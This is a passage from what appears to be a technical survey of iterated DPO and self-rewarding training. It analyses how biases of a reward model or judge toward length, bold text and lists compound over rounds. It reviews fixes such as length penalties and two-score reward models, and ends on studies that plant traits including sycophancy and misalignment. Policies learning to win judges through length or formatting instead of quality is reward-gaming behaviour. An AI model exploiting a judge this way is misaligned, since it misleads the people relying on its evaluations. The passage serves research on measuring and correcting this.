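The iterated model used about as much formatting after its first round, on 20,000 prompts, as the offline model did after training on 60,000. Tripling the prompts within a round therefore had little effect on formatting, but the second and third rounds had a large effect.

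Both DPO runs used the same loss, judge and number of labels, so none of these can explain why one model used bold text in 4% of its answers and the other in 27%. The iterated model trained on fresh answers and its reference policy moved, but the experiment didn't test these two changes separately. Because a judge's preferences accumulate whenever the reference policy moves, some of the increase might have occurred even with old answers. A run with fresh answers and a fixed reference policy would separate the two causes.

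PPO's result suggests that fresh answers matter under a different loss too, at least for bold text. But PPO's KL penalty started at 0.01, compared with a β of 0.1 for DPO, so the policy was also freer to move away from the reference model. For lists, PPO ended only two points above offline DPO.

Bold text and lists also spread much more slowly than they would have if every round had shifted their log-odds as far as offline DPO did. At that rate, three rounds would have put bold text in 86% of answers and lists in 80%. The three rounds actually shifted the log-odds 1.9 times as far as offline DPO for bold text and 1.6 times as far for lists.

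The deliberate bias makes this case artificial, but similar drift occurs without it. Other researchers had already applied iterated DPO to the same starting model, using a reward model trained on more preference data and with no added bias. Their model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a single round of DPO increased both kinds of formatting even when the reward model was trained on data with no formatted answers.

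Besides using more formatting, the iterated model improved its score on GSM8K's math problems from 76.9% to 80.5%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every round. Some of the AlpacaEval 2 gain may come from the formatting itself, since the benchmark's judge is GPT-4 Turbo and the score adjusts for length but not for formatting.

### Length-controlled win rates

The length-adjusted score, usually called the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as those of the baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced it after developers had raised their AlpacaEval scores by making answers longer. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices on the benchmark's 805 prompts:

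$$\text{log-odds of a win} = \theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{difference in length}}{s}\right) + \psi \gamma_x$$

Here θ represents the model's general quality, φ the effect of length, and ψγₓ how the difficulty of prompt x affects the comparison. The constant s is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh levels off, each extra sentence counts for less once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. To get the controlled rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates over all prompts. For example, if the other two terms sum to zero and the length term is 0.4, the uncontrolled win rate is 60% and the controlled rate is 50%.

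The length adjustment removes most of the benefit of writing more. GPT-4 Preview's raw win rate was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. After the adjustment, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length can still affect the controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the controlled win rate of a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the answer length specified in the instructions.

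### Length over three rounds

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how three rounds of DPO affect answer length. They trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first round used existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked. In the next two rounds, the latest model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the same 34-billion-parameter reward model chose between them. The latest model also served as the reference policy. They also ran a version with a length penalty from the second round on.

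| Training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 | 13.0% |
| DPO, one round | 30.4% | 29.6% | about 2,000 | 22.1% |
| Iterated DPO, three rounds | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 | 18.1% |
| Iterated DPO with length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 | 20.7% |

Answers from GPT-4 Preview, the baseline in these comparisons, had an average length of 2,049, so the unpenalized model's answers were almost three times as long. The paper does not give the unit, but its printed samples imply that it is characters, and 2,000 characters is a little over 300 words. At least one of the longest answers reached the generation limit, so the average may have been higher without the limit.

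The model trained without the length penalty beat GPT-4 Preview on raw win rate, but its length-controlled win rate was 12 points lower, so much of that success came from length. (The paper's text gives 12% as the controlled rate itself, but its results table shows that 12 points is the gap.) Three rounds without the penalty did worse than one on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests.

In one sample, the unpenalized model was asked why the moon is visible during the day. It gave a numbered list of reasons and a summary, then a second numbered list and summary, then bullet points repeating the same material. It also wrongly stated that a full moon appears brighter than the sun.

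Training for longer did not have the same effect as running new rounds. Liu and colleagues found no significant gain from training on the first round's pairs more than once.

### Why a length penalty can keep up

The penalty, which Park and colleagues had introduced for a single round, deducts a fixed amount α for every token. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.02, twice the value in the earlier example.

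In repeated training the penalty accumulates along with the judge's preference, because the loss applies it again in each round. Suppose the judge's reward rises by c for each extra token. With exact optimization and a moving reference policy, T penalized rounds then change an answer's log-probability by

$$\frac{T\,(c - \alpha)}{\beta}$$

per token, apart from the effects of other features and the rescaling for each prompt. If α equals c, length stays out of the accumulation however many rounds there are. If α is smaller, answers still grow, only more slowly, and if it is larger, they shrink. With the penalty, average length was 2,058 after the first round, 1,938 after the second and 2,045 after the third, which suggests that 0.02 was close to the right value for this judge.

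### What the repairs cost

The length penalty improved the controlled win rate, but the GSM8K mathematics score fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Liu and colleagues report no GSM8K score for the unpenalized model, so either the penalty or the repetition could have caused the drop. The penalty also does not address layout, and the shorter answers in the printed samples are still numbered lists with bold headings.

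Another approach is to repair the reward model before training the policy. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The simpler one deletes every pair in which either answer has bold text or a list. The other trains a reward model that outputs two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. The sum of the two has to predict the judge's choices. An additional loss pushes the correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting toward zero, and makes the formatting score absorb it. Afterwards, developers discard the formatting score. (One sentence in the paper names the wrong score as the one to keep.)

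The table shows how often each reward model picked the formatted version of an otherwise identical pair, and its accuracy on three parts of RewardBench.

| Reward model | Picks bold text | Picks lists | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

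Deletion removed 57% of the training pairs, and accuracy fell in every category. It also leaves a reward model with no evidence about formatting, and in that condition 100 new pairs were enough to create a strong preference.

Training two scores barely reduced accuracy, but only after a correction. Fewer than 2% of answers had bold text, so many training batches contained none, and the correlation in the additional loss became unstable. In the first version, removing the preference for bold text lowered accuracy on difficult chat from 71.4% to 63.3%. Grouping the formatted pairs together, and skipping the additional loss for batches without any, fixed the problem.

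Retraining a reward model to remove some biases can strengthen others. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, picked lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for FsfairX. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had mixed results when they added training pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to be wordier, vaguer or heavier in jargon. Averaged over five features, the reward model disagreed with most people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, with no loss on RewardBench. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points. For lists, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original model already chose lists about as often as people did and the retrained model chose them less often.

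That last result reveals a disagreement about how often a repaired judge should pick the formatted version. Zhang and colleagues aim for half the time, while Bharadwaj and colleagues aim for as often as people would. If lists really do make answers easier to follow, the target of one half removes a useful preference. But if readers choose lists only because they look thorough, matching readers' choices leaves that bias in the judge.

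Two methods also work on the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text while the model scores answers, without retraining it. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test built from real votes in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model passes only if it scores the shorter answer higher when people preferred it.

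Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a policy for several rounds on a repaired reward model. A reward model must be much less biased for repeated rounds than for ordinary use, because small preferences add up. The model with two scores still picked lists 53% of the time. If it favors lists equally when choosing between ordinary answers, its preference is slightly stronger than the 52.5% that put a feature in nearly every answer in the earlier five-round example. A test with 200 pairs can't reliably detect a preference this small, since its margin of error is about seven points either way. Distinguishing a 52.5% preference from no preference takes roughly 1,600 pairs.

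## Rounds in which the judge changes

The judge in repeated DPO can change in three ways. Developers may replace or retrain it between rounds, as Meta did with its reward model for Llama 3. If the policy judges its own answers, each update also changes the judge. A judge with fixed weights and instructions can still become less accurate as the policy's answers become less like the answers developers tested it on.

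When the judge changes every round, each judge's quirks affect only one round of training. Whether this is safer than using a fixed judge depends on how much the judges have in common.

### How the preferences of different judges add up

If each round uses the last round's model as its reference policy, the rewards of successive judges add up. Suppose the judge in round t gives some feature of style a reward of

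$$b_t = m + s\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here m is a bias that all the judges share, s is the typical size of a judge's individual taste, and ε with the subscript t is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After T rounds of exact optimization, the feature's log-odds have shifted by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t = \frac{T m}{\beta} + \frac{s}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t$$

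The effect of the tastes the judges share grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Their individual tastes partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum is s√T/β, which grows only as the square root of T.

For example, suppose that m is 0.05 and that s and β are both 0.1. A reward of 0.05 means that the judges, on average, pick the answer with the feature in about 51% of otherwise equal pairs. The shared bias then adds 0.5 to the log-odds in every round, while the combined effect of individual tastes has a standard deviation of 1 after one round and 2 after four. The shared bias also adds up to 2 by round four, and after that it is the larger of the two. The table gives the likely share of answers with the feature if it starts at 10%. Each range runs from one standard deviation below the average shift to one above, which covers about two thirds of cases.

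| Rounds | With a shared bias of 0.05 | With no shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% to 33% | 4% to 23% |
| 4 | 10% to 86% | 1% to 45% |
| 9 | 33% to 99.5% | 0.5% to 69% |
| 16 | 86% to 99.99% | 0.2% to 86% |

This idealized calculation uses invented numbers, but it implies that a model's writing drifts even when the judges share no bias. After 16 rounds, the feature may be almost gone or may appear in most answers. Nothing returns it to its original frequency, because each round starts from the model the previous round produced. If the original model were the reference policy in every round, the optimum would depend only on the current judge, and the spread of possible outcomes would stay at its first-round size.

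Using a panel of judges in each round reduces the random drift caused by individual judges' biases, but not the steady drift caused by biases they share. Averaging the rewards of four judges halves the random drift, so the steady drift matches it in the first round instead of the fourth. Among real judges, GPT-4 Turbo, ArmoRM and FsfairX all strongly favoured bold text but disagreed about emojis, so a developer who rotated among them should expect the use of bold text to rise steadily and the use of emojis to rise and fall.

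### A model that scores its own answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) describes the best-known system with a changing judge. The system started with Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three scores out of five. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO, and the trained model wrote and judged the answers for the next round. The paper counts the supervised fine-tuning as the first of its three rounds, so only two used DPO.

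| Round | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, not adjusted for length | Judging accuracy | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (supervised fine-tuning) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 (DPO) | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 (DPO) | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Judging accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people, rose even though the DPO pairs contained almost nothing that looked like a judging task. Yuan and colleagues think the model became a better judge because it got better at following instructions in general. They hoped that each improvement would make the next one possible.

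The evidence for such a circle is modest. The worked examples had raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two DPO rounds together added only 3 points. The test pairs also came from human-written answers, so they show little about how well the model judged its own answers, which more than doubled in length over the rounds. The researchers acknowledged that length may have contributed to the win rates. They too preferred the later models' answers in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but people also tend to favour longer text.

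The judge changed between rounds, but its scoring rubric stayed the same. The rubric gave the fourth point to an answer that was well organized and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth to one that was also expert and engaging. In the arithmetic above, a fixed rubric contributes to m, the bias common to all rounds. Claude 2, a separate model, also influenced each DPO round, because the researchers used its verdicts to decide when to stop training.

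### Training the judge as well

When DPO trains a self-rewarding model to write, the model's judging changes only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds training for the judge. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt and 11 judgements of each answer. For the answer whose scores varied most, the same model compared the judgements two at a time and decided which applied the rubric more accurately. The best and worst judgements formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the model on these pairs along with the ordinary pairs of answers.

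The researchers also changed how they picked the answers, choosing the shortest of those that scored near the top and rejecting the longest of those that scored near the bottom. They compared their method with plain self-rewarding under the same length rule.

| Round | Self-rewarding, length-controlled win rate | Meta-rewarding, length-controlled win rate | Meta-rewarding, average length |
|---|---|---|---|
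| Before the first round | 25.5% | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 2,003 |

Answer length barely changed over four rounds under either method, so a simple rule applied in every round can hold a feature steady even while the judge changes. The rule covered only answer length, and the judgements needed a separate limit because the model also preferred longer ones.

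The benefit of training the judge is less certain. Meta-rewarding trained the judge only in the first two rounds, yet its lead shrank to 0.6 points in the third round, then grew to 4 in the fourth. Each method was run only once, so part of the final gap could be chance.

### The implicit reward as a judge

Chen and colleagues compared DICE, which uses the policy's implicit reward as the judge, with a baseline in which the model scored its own answers out of five, as in self-rewarding, but was not trained to judge. They ran three rounds, starting from two models that had already had one round of DPO.

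| Starting model and judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, scores its own answers | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, implicit reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Zephyr 7B, scores its own answers | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, implicit reward | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In the third round, the self-judging Llama 3 fell below its starting point, and both DICE models lost most of their gains. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed. Errors in the implicit reward are another possible cause, since DICE passes them on from round to round.

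The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs from the first round, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same preference data. Razin and colleagues had found that implicit rewards generalize worse than separate reward models, especially to unfamiliar answers. The results may differ because the answers here came from the same model that supplied the implicit reward. The researchers did not repeat the comparison for later rounds, when the answers had moved further from the original data.

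DICE chooses a new length penalty in each round so that chosen and rejected answers have nearly equal average lengths. In a one-round test on Zephyr with only new pairs, this penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3% to 18.9% and cut average length from 2,570 to 2,109 characters. Doubling the penalty cut average length to 876 characters but lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

### Retraining the judge on new answers

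One reason to change the judge between rounds is that the old reward model was not trained on the new policy's mistakes. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on mathematics with Qwen2.5 7B in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. In each round, the latest model solved training problems, DeepSeek-V3 marked the individual steps, and they retrained the reward model on those marks. The retrained reward model then selected pairs for the next round of DPO. The policy's average score on four sets of problems rose from 56.7 to 62.7, then 64.0, then 65.8.

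Tu and colleagues tested the reward models by having each one pick the best of 64 solutions by the current policy. The updated reward model did slightly better than the previous round's in every round, by 0.5 points in the first two and 0.3 in the third. They did not run the same three rounds with a frozen reward model, so the experiment can't show how much of the policy's improvement came from updating it. Every reward model also learned from DeepSeek-V3's marks, so the updates did not add a new source of judgment.

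Mathematics is a hard test for a model that judges its own work, because a wrong solution can look convincing. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding on a 72-billion-parameter model. Its average accuracy on six tests was 57.1% after supervised fine-tuning, then 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8% after successive rounds of DPO. When the model compared possible next steps instead of scoring whole solutions, its accuracy started at 55.9% and was 59.4%, 59.3% and 60.6% after successive rounds.

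These averages exaggerate the contrast because they give equal weight to two contests with only 30 and 40 problems, where one problem is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. The last drop under ordinary self-rewarding comes entirely from six problems in those contests, and eight problems account for most of the gain from judging step by step.

### What the convergence guarantees assume

In a paper of January 2026, revised in early February, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, gave the first mathematical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. They replace the written judgement with something easier to analyse: the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy, with the current model as the reference policy, gives

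$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, each round raises every probability to the 11th power and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. After one exact round, the first answer has 92% and the second 8%. After two rounds, the odds favor the first answer over the second by about 500 billion to one. An unchanged judge would add the same amount to the log-odds in each round, but here the judge's preference grows along with the policy's, so each round multiplies the log-odds by 11. This happens even if the second answer is better, because nothing in the process tests for that.

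The guarantee concerns the model's confidence in its own most likely answer. It limits how often, after T rounds with n pairs each, the model gives that answer a probability of no more than 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left( \frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{(T-1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}} \right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its top answer to any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the runner-up. κ₀ is the average of one divided by the probability of the starting model's top answer, so it is large when that model is unsure. Fu and colleagues also assume that the network can represent each round's best policy exactly and that all answers have the same length. Without equal lengths, this reward would favour short answers, since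 every extra token lowers the log-probability.

The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the researchers take this to be why self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. But c covers the starting model too, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, and the second term is never larger than the first. Further rounds can therefore at most halve the limit. The limit is also too loose to be useful for long answers. If a model's top answer has 300 tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each, c is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Leaving constants aside, the limit is then uninformative until each round has more than 50 trillion pairs.

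The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a model can converge on its own preferences, but not that people would share them. The third-round losses in the DICE experiments suggest that they may not.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, list self-preference among the known biases of language-model judges. A judge with this bias tends to favour answers from its own model family. The effect on DPO depends on which model wrote each answer in a pair. When the policy wrote both, a fixed bonus for the policy's writing cancels, as β log Z(x) does. When another model wrote one, the bonus remains and rewards every difference between the policy's prose and the other model's, good or bad.

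Self-preference can also matter when the policy wrote both answers, if the judge favours the one more typical of its own writing. The log-probability reward of Fu and colleagues is the extreme case. In every round, it would make common phrasings more common at the expense of rare ones, whether or not they were better.

Preference leakage, a related problem, can occur when the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same, belong to one family, or learned from each other's output. The judge may then score inherited habits as quality. Maiya and colleagues' persona experiments carried this risk because GLM 4.5 Air was both teacher and judge. Replacing a judge with its successor from the same company wouldn't necessarily help, because any habits the two share would remain a source of bias.

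### Checking a judge for consistency

Two methods look for unreliable labels by comparing judges that the training process already contains. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, observed that self-rewarding forces a model to choose even between two equally good answers, and they suspect that the resulting errors build up over rounds. Their method ranks the new answers twice, by the implicit rewards of the current model and of the previous round's model, and converts the agreement between the rankings into a consistency rate C. The loss then gives the label a weight of C and the opposite label a weight of 1 − C:

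$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1 - C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^-, y^+)$$

Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, this loss is lowest at a finite margin, ln(C/(1 − C)). That margin is 2.2 when C is 0.9, 0.4 when C is 0.6, and zero when the two rankings agree no more often than chance. Wang and colleagues report better alignment and more consistent rewards than with plain self-rewarding.

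*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges inside the same model, its written scores and its implicit reward. With Mistral 7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, the rate expected by chance. The paper's method, SCIR, trains the two judges to agree and runs DPO only on the pairs where they do.

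They also tested ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral 7B Instruct, which gives one of the clearest pictures of what a self-judging model learns.

| Round | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

After the first round, the raw win rate kept rising while the length-controlled rate fell, so the later gains came from longer answers. With SCIR, the length-controlled rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds, and answer length ended at 2,161. But SCIR also included a length penalty from the second round on, so both the penalty and consistency kept answers short.

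Results on the weaker Mistral 7B base model, where the penalty began only in the third round, help separate the effect of the penalty from that of agreement between judges. In two rounds without the penalty, SCIR's answers grew from 953 to 1,753 characters, while ordinary self-rewarding's grew from 965 to only 1,125. SCIR's answers also improved much more after adjusting for length, so some of the extra text was probably useful. Still, agreement between judges did not stop the answers from getting longer.

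Comparing judges can reveal biases that differ between them, but it won't reveal a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers. Consistency checks therefore reduce only the drift caused by differences between judges. The drift caused by shared biases remains, and it matters more as the rounds continue.

### A fixed judge and unfamiliar answers

Kleinkop and colleagues call it judge drift when a fixed judge agrees less with people as the cases it sees change. They studied this in evaluation, without training any policy. Judges based on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 rated 500 turns of online shopping conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Partway through, they abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. As human ratings came in, an optimizer periodically rewrote the judge's instructions so that its ratings would match the human ones.

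In one set of runs, rewriting the scoring rubric reduced the GPT judge's typical error to 0.37 points, 58% lower than with its original instructions. Right after the judge changed, the error was 0.66, 12% higher than with the original instructions. Further rewriting reduced it to 0.52 by the end, 25% lower than with the original instructions. All 12 optimizer setups lost some of their advantage when the judge changed. By the end, all of them again beat the original instructions, but most did not regain their earlier lead.

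A judge tuned closely to earlier answers can therefore be less accurate on new ones than an untuned judge. Repeated DPO makes this more likely because the policy itself shifts the mix of answers toward whatever the judge overrates. The shopping experiment also had an immediate human rating for every case, which developers seldom have. With occasional or disputed ratings, recalibration would be slower and less accurate.

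### What is peculiar to DPO

In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (November 2026), Raj, Malik and colleagues changed the reward between rounds, but did not use DPO. They trained a model for English and eight Indian languages. The first round used GRPO with rewards based mainly on checkable tasks, including instructions in Indian languages. The second used GRPO with a frozen language model as the judge. The third used no reward, and trained the model to match the token probabilities of the model from the first round.

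The researchers tracked how well the model answered questions with a short phrase copied from a passage in an Indian language. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct phrase, was 50.4 after the first round, 17.7 after the second and 47.1 after the third. These scores come from one model and one test. The median answer from a related model trained against the same judge grew from 14 characters to between 83 and 210, depending on the settings and the checkpoint, although the reward included length control and a bonus for the shortest answer. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge may rate fuller answers above copied phrases, but they did not measure whether it does.

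Drift under a change of judge can therefore occur in any method, including DPO, that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty and takes the last round's model as its reference policy, as the second round here did. In all such methods, the rewards from each round add up. In the exact solution, the first round's reward stays in the sum, so a later judge can undo its effect only by preferring the opposite. But a real network can also lose a skill that no later reward protects. Matching the earlier model worked because it pulled the policy back toward a fixed model, much as keeping an old reference policy would.

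In iterated DPO, the judge labels a batch of answers before each round of training starts. A developer who plans to change judges can have both the old and the new one label that batch, read the pairs on which they disagree, and count the features that the new judge favours, all before training changes the policy. Online DPO doesn't allow this because the judge labels answers during training. GRPO also scores new answers throughout a run, so a frozen judge may have to score unfamiliar text within a single round.

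DPO also produces an implicit reward that reflects the last judge's style preferences. If a developer uses that reward to label the next round's preference pairs, as in DICE, the old judge still influences training after being replaced.

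## Whether a trait grows when a model keeps learning from itself

In the experiments so far, drift came mainly from the judge, as each round moved the model toward whatever the judge preferred. A model that trains on its own answers might also amplify traits it already has. For example, a slightly cheerful model could become more cheerful by learning from its own cheerful answers, even if the judge doesn't favor cheerfulness. A theory from the study of human language predicts this kind of growth, and several studies have tested this prediction on language models.

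### Iterated learning

Iterated learning means learning from someone who learned in the same way, as children learn a language from parents who learned it from their own parents. In *Iterated Learning*, Smith (2025) traces the experimental method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In experiments published in 1932, one person studied a story or picture and reproduced it from memory, and the next person studied the reproduction. Each person's omissions and additions passed down the chain.

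*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews 20 years of work on this process, including simulations in which artificial learners pass on a small language. Each learner sees only a sample of what the previous one could say. Regular patterns survive this bottleneck because a learner can reconstruct them from a few examples, while an arbitrary expression survives only if the learner happens to see it. The languages become more regular over time and, up to a limit, this happens faster when learners see less.

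Griffiths and Kalish put the process in mathematical form in 2007. Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), the probability it gives to each hypothesis h about the language before seeing any examples. After seeing examples d, it updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\, P(h)$$

The effect over many generations depends on what the learner does with the result. Suppose writers are either warm or neutral. A warm writer produces a warm answer 80% of the time, and a neutral writer 20% of the time. Each new writer starts with a 51% prior for the warm style and sees two answers by the previous writer.

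If new writers choose a style at random according to the updated probabilities, 51% of writers are warm in the long run, the same as the prior. If they always choose the more probable style, the prior tips the choice to warm whenever one answer is warm and the other neutral. A neutral writer's successor is then warm 36% of the time and a warm writer's successor is neutral 4% of the time, so 90% of writers are warm in the long run. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes the same contrast in research on language change, where learners who sample converge on the prior and learners who pick the most probable hypothesis may amplify a weak bias.

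### A theorem about growing biases

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to language models that train on their own output. In each generation, a new learner imitates the previous one's examples, a filter removes hypotheses that fail at some task, and the learner writes examples for the next generation. In iterated DPO, a judge acts as the filter.

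Their theorem states that after enough generations, the learners settle on a single hypothesis. It is a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the filter. In the proof, each generation in effect chooses the h that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{m} \log P(h) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t-1}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

Here m is the number of examples, and p(· | h) is the distribution of text that a learner with hypothesis h writes. Like the RLHF objective, this is a bonus minus a KL penalty, with the previous generation as the reference. Keeping the old hypothesis incurs no KL penalty, so a new one can replace it only if its prior probability is at least as high. The prior probability therefore never falls from one generation to the next. More examples weaken the prior's influence, and the chain can stop at a local maximum if every hypothesis with a higher prior probability is too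 different from the current one.

The theorem assumes that all generations share one prior, follow Bayes' rule, pick the most probable hypothesis and see enough examples that chance doesn't matter. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, judges rank answers instead of ruling out hypotheses, and developers usually stop training before a model has fully learned its examples. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) also caution that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

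DPO also differs from the theory because it compares two answers. The theorem predicts that a trait the judge ignores will move toward a peak of the prior, while the DPO formula predicts that the trait will keep its original odds.

### Tests on acronyms and length

Ren and colleagues first tested the theory without changing any model's parameters. They gave a model 20 acronyms with their expansions, asked for 20 more, and used each new set as the examples for the next generation. Models tend to produce common words, so they counted how many acronyms were ordinary English words. When 4 of the first 20 were ordinary words, the share rose to 94% by the last generation. When they passed on only acronyms that were not ordinary words, the share ended at 25%, although results varied widely between runs.

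The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B with online DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. A language model acting as judge ranked several new answers by helpfulness, and the best and worst became a training pair. Average length kept rising along with the win rate, and the answers became much longer than those of the fine-tuned starting model or a model trained with reward-model RLHF. When the researchers told the judge that it was "laconic" and preferred concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. A stronger instruction to favor brevity made the answers much less helpful.

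The DPO test doesn't show that the model's own prior caused the growth. Language-model judges often prefer long answers, and changing only the judge's instructions changed how much length grew. A judge that prefers long answers would produce the same result even if the model had no tendency toward length. A better test would use a judge whose choices don't depend on length. Fu and Xue came close with runs that reversed half the labels, which made the labels uninformative, but they did not report whether the model's style changed.

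### Ten generations of self-training

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used the theory to predict which parts of a language change first. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety in models that train on their own output. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the original base model on them with supervised fine-tuning and no preference pairs. Because every generation started from the same base model, changes could pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

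Rare forms disappeared first. After ten generations, Llama 2 7B kept 32% of the original variety in the rarest quarter of sentence constructions and 88% in the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less common, with "wringed" replacing "wrung", one of the rare forms, by the third generation.

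A measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Guo and colleagues point out that steadily amplifying a bias would not produce this reversal. The same rise and fall occurred when the first generation learned from artificially regular text, so the early rise was not just the removal of irregularities.

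Selecting passages for quality made a large difference. A larger model scored each passage on whether it answered questions, stayed consistent and held up when summarized, and the researchers kept the best 70%. The structure score ended at 0.48 with this filter and at 0.33 when they kept a random 70%, which was about the same as with no selection. Irregular verbs still declined by 15% with the quality filter, so it slowed this unrelated change but didn't stop it.

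### Seven traits and three kinds of training

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, a May 2026 paper by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, tested whether personality traits and beliefs grow in the same way. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers planted one of seven traits in a model:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone;
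- "lucky", a superstitious optimism;
- sycophancy;
- hopelessness;
- misanthropy;
- misalignment, taught with examples of risky financial advice;
- pessimism about shares in the chip company NVIDIA.

The researchers then trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. For each trait, GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to 12 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or any later one was at least 15 points higher than in the model first given the trait.

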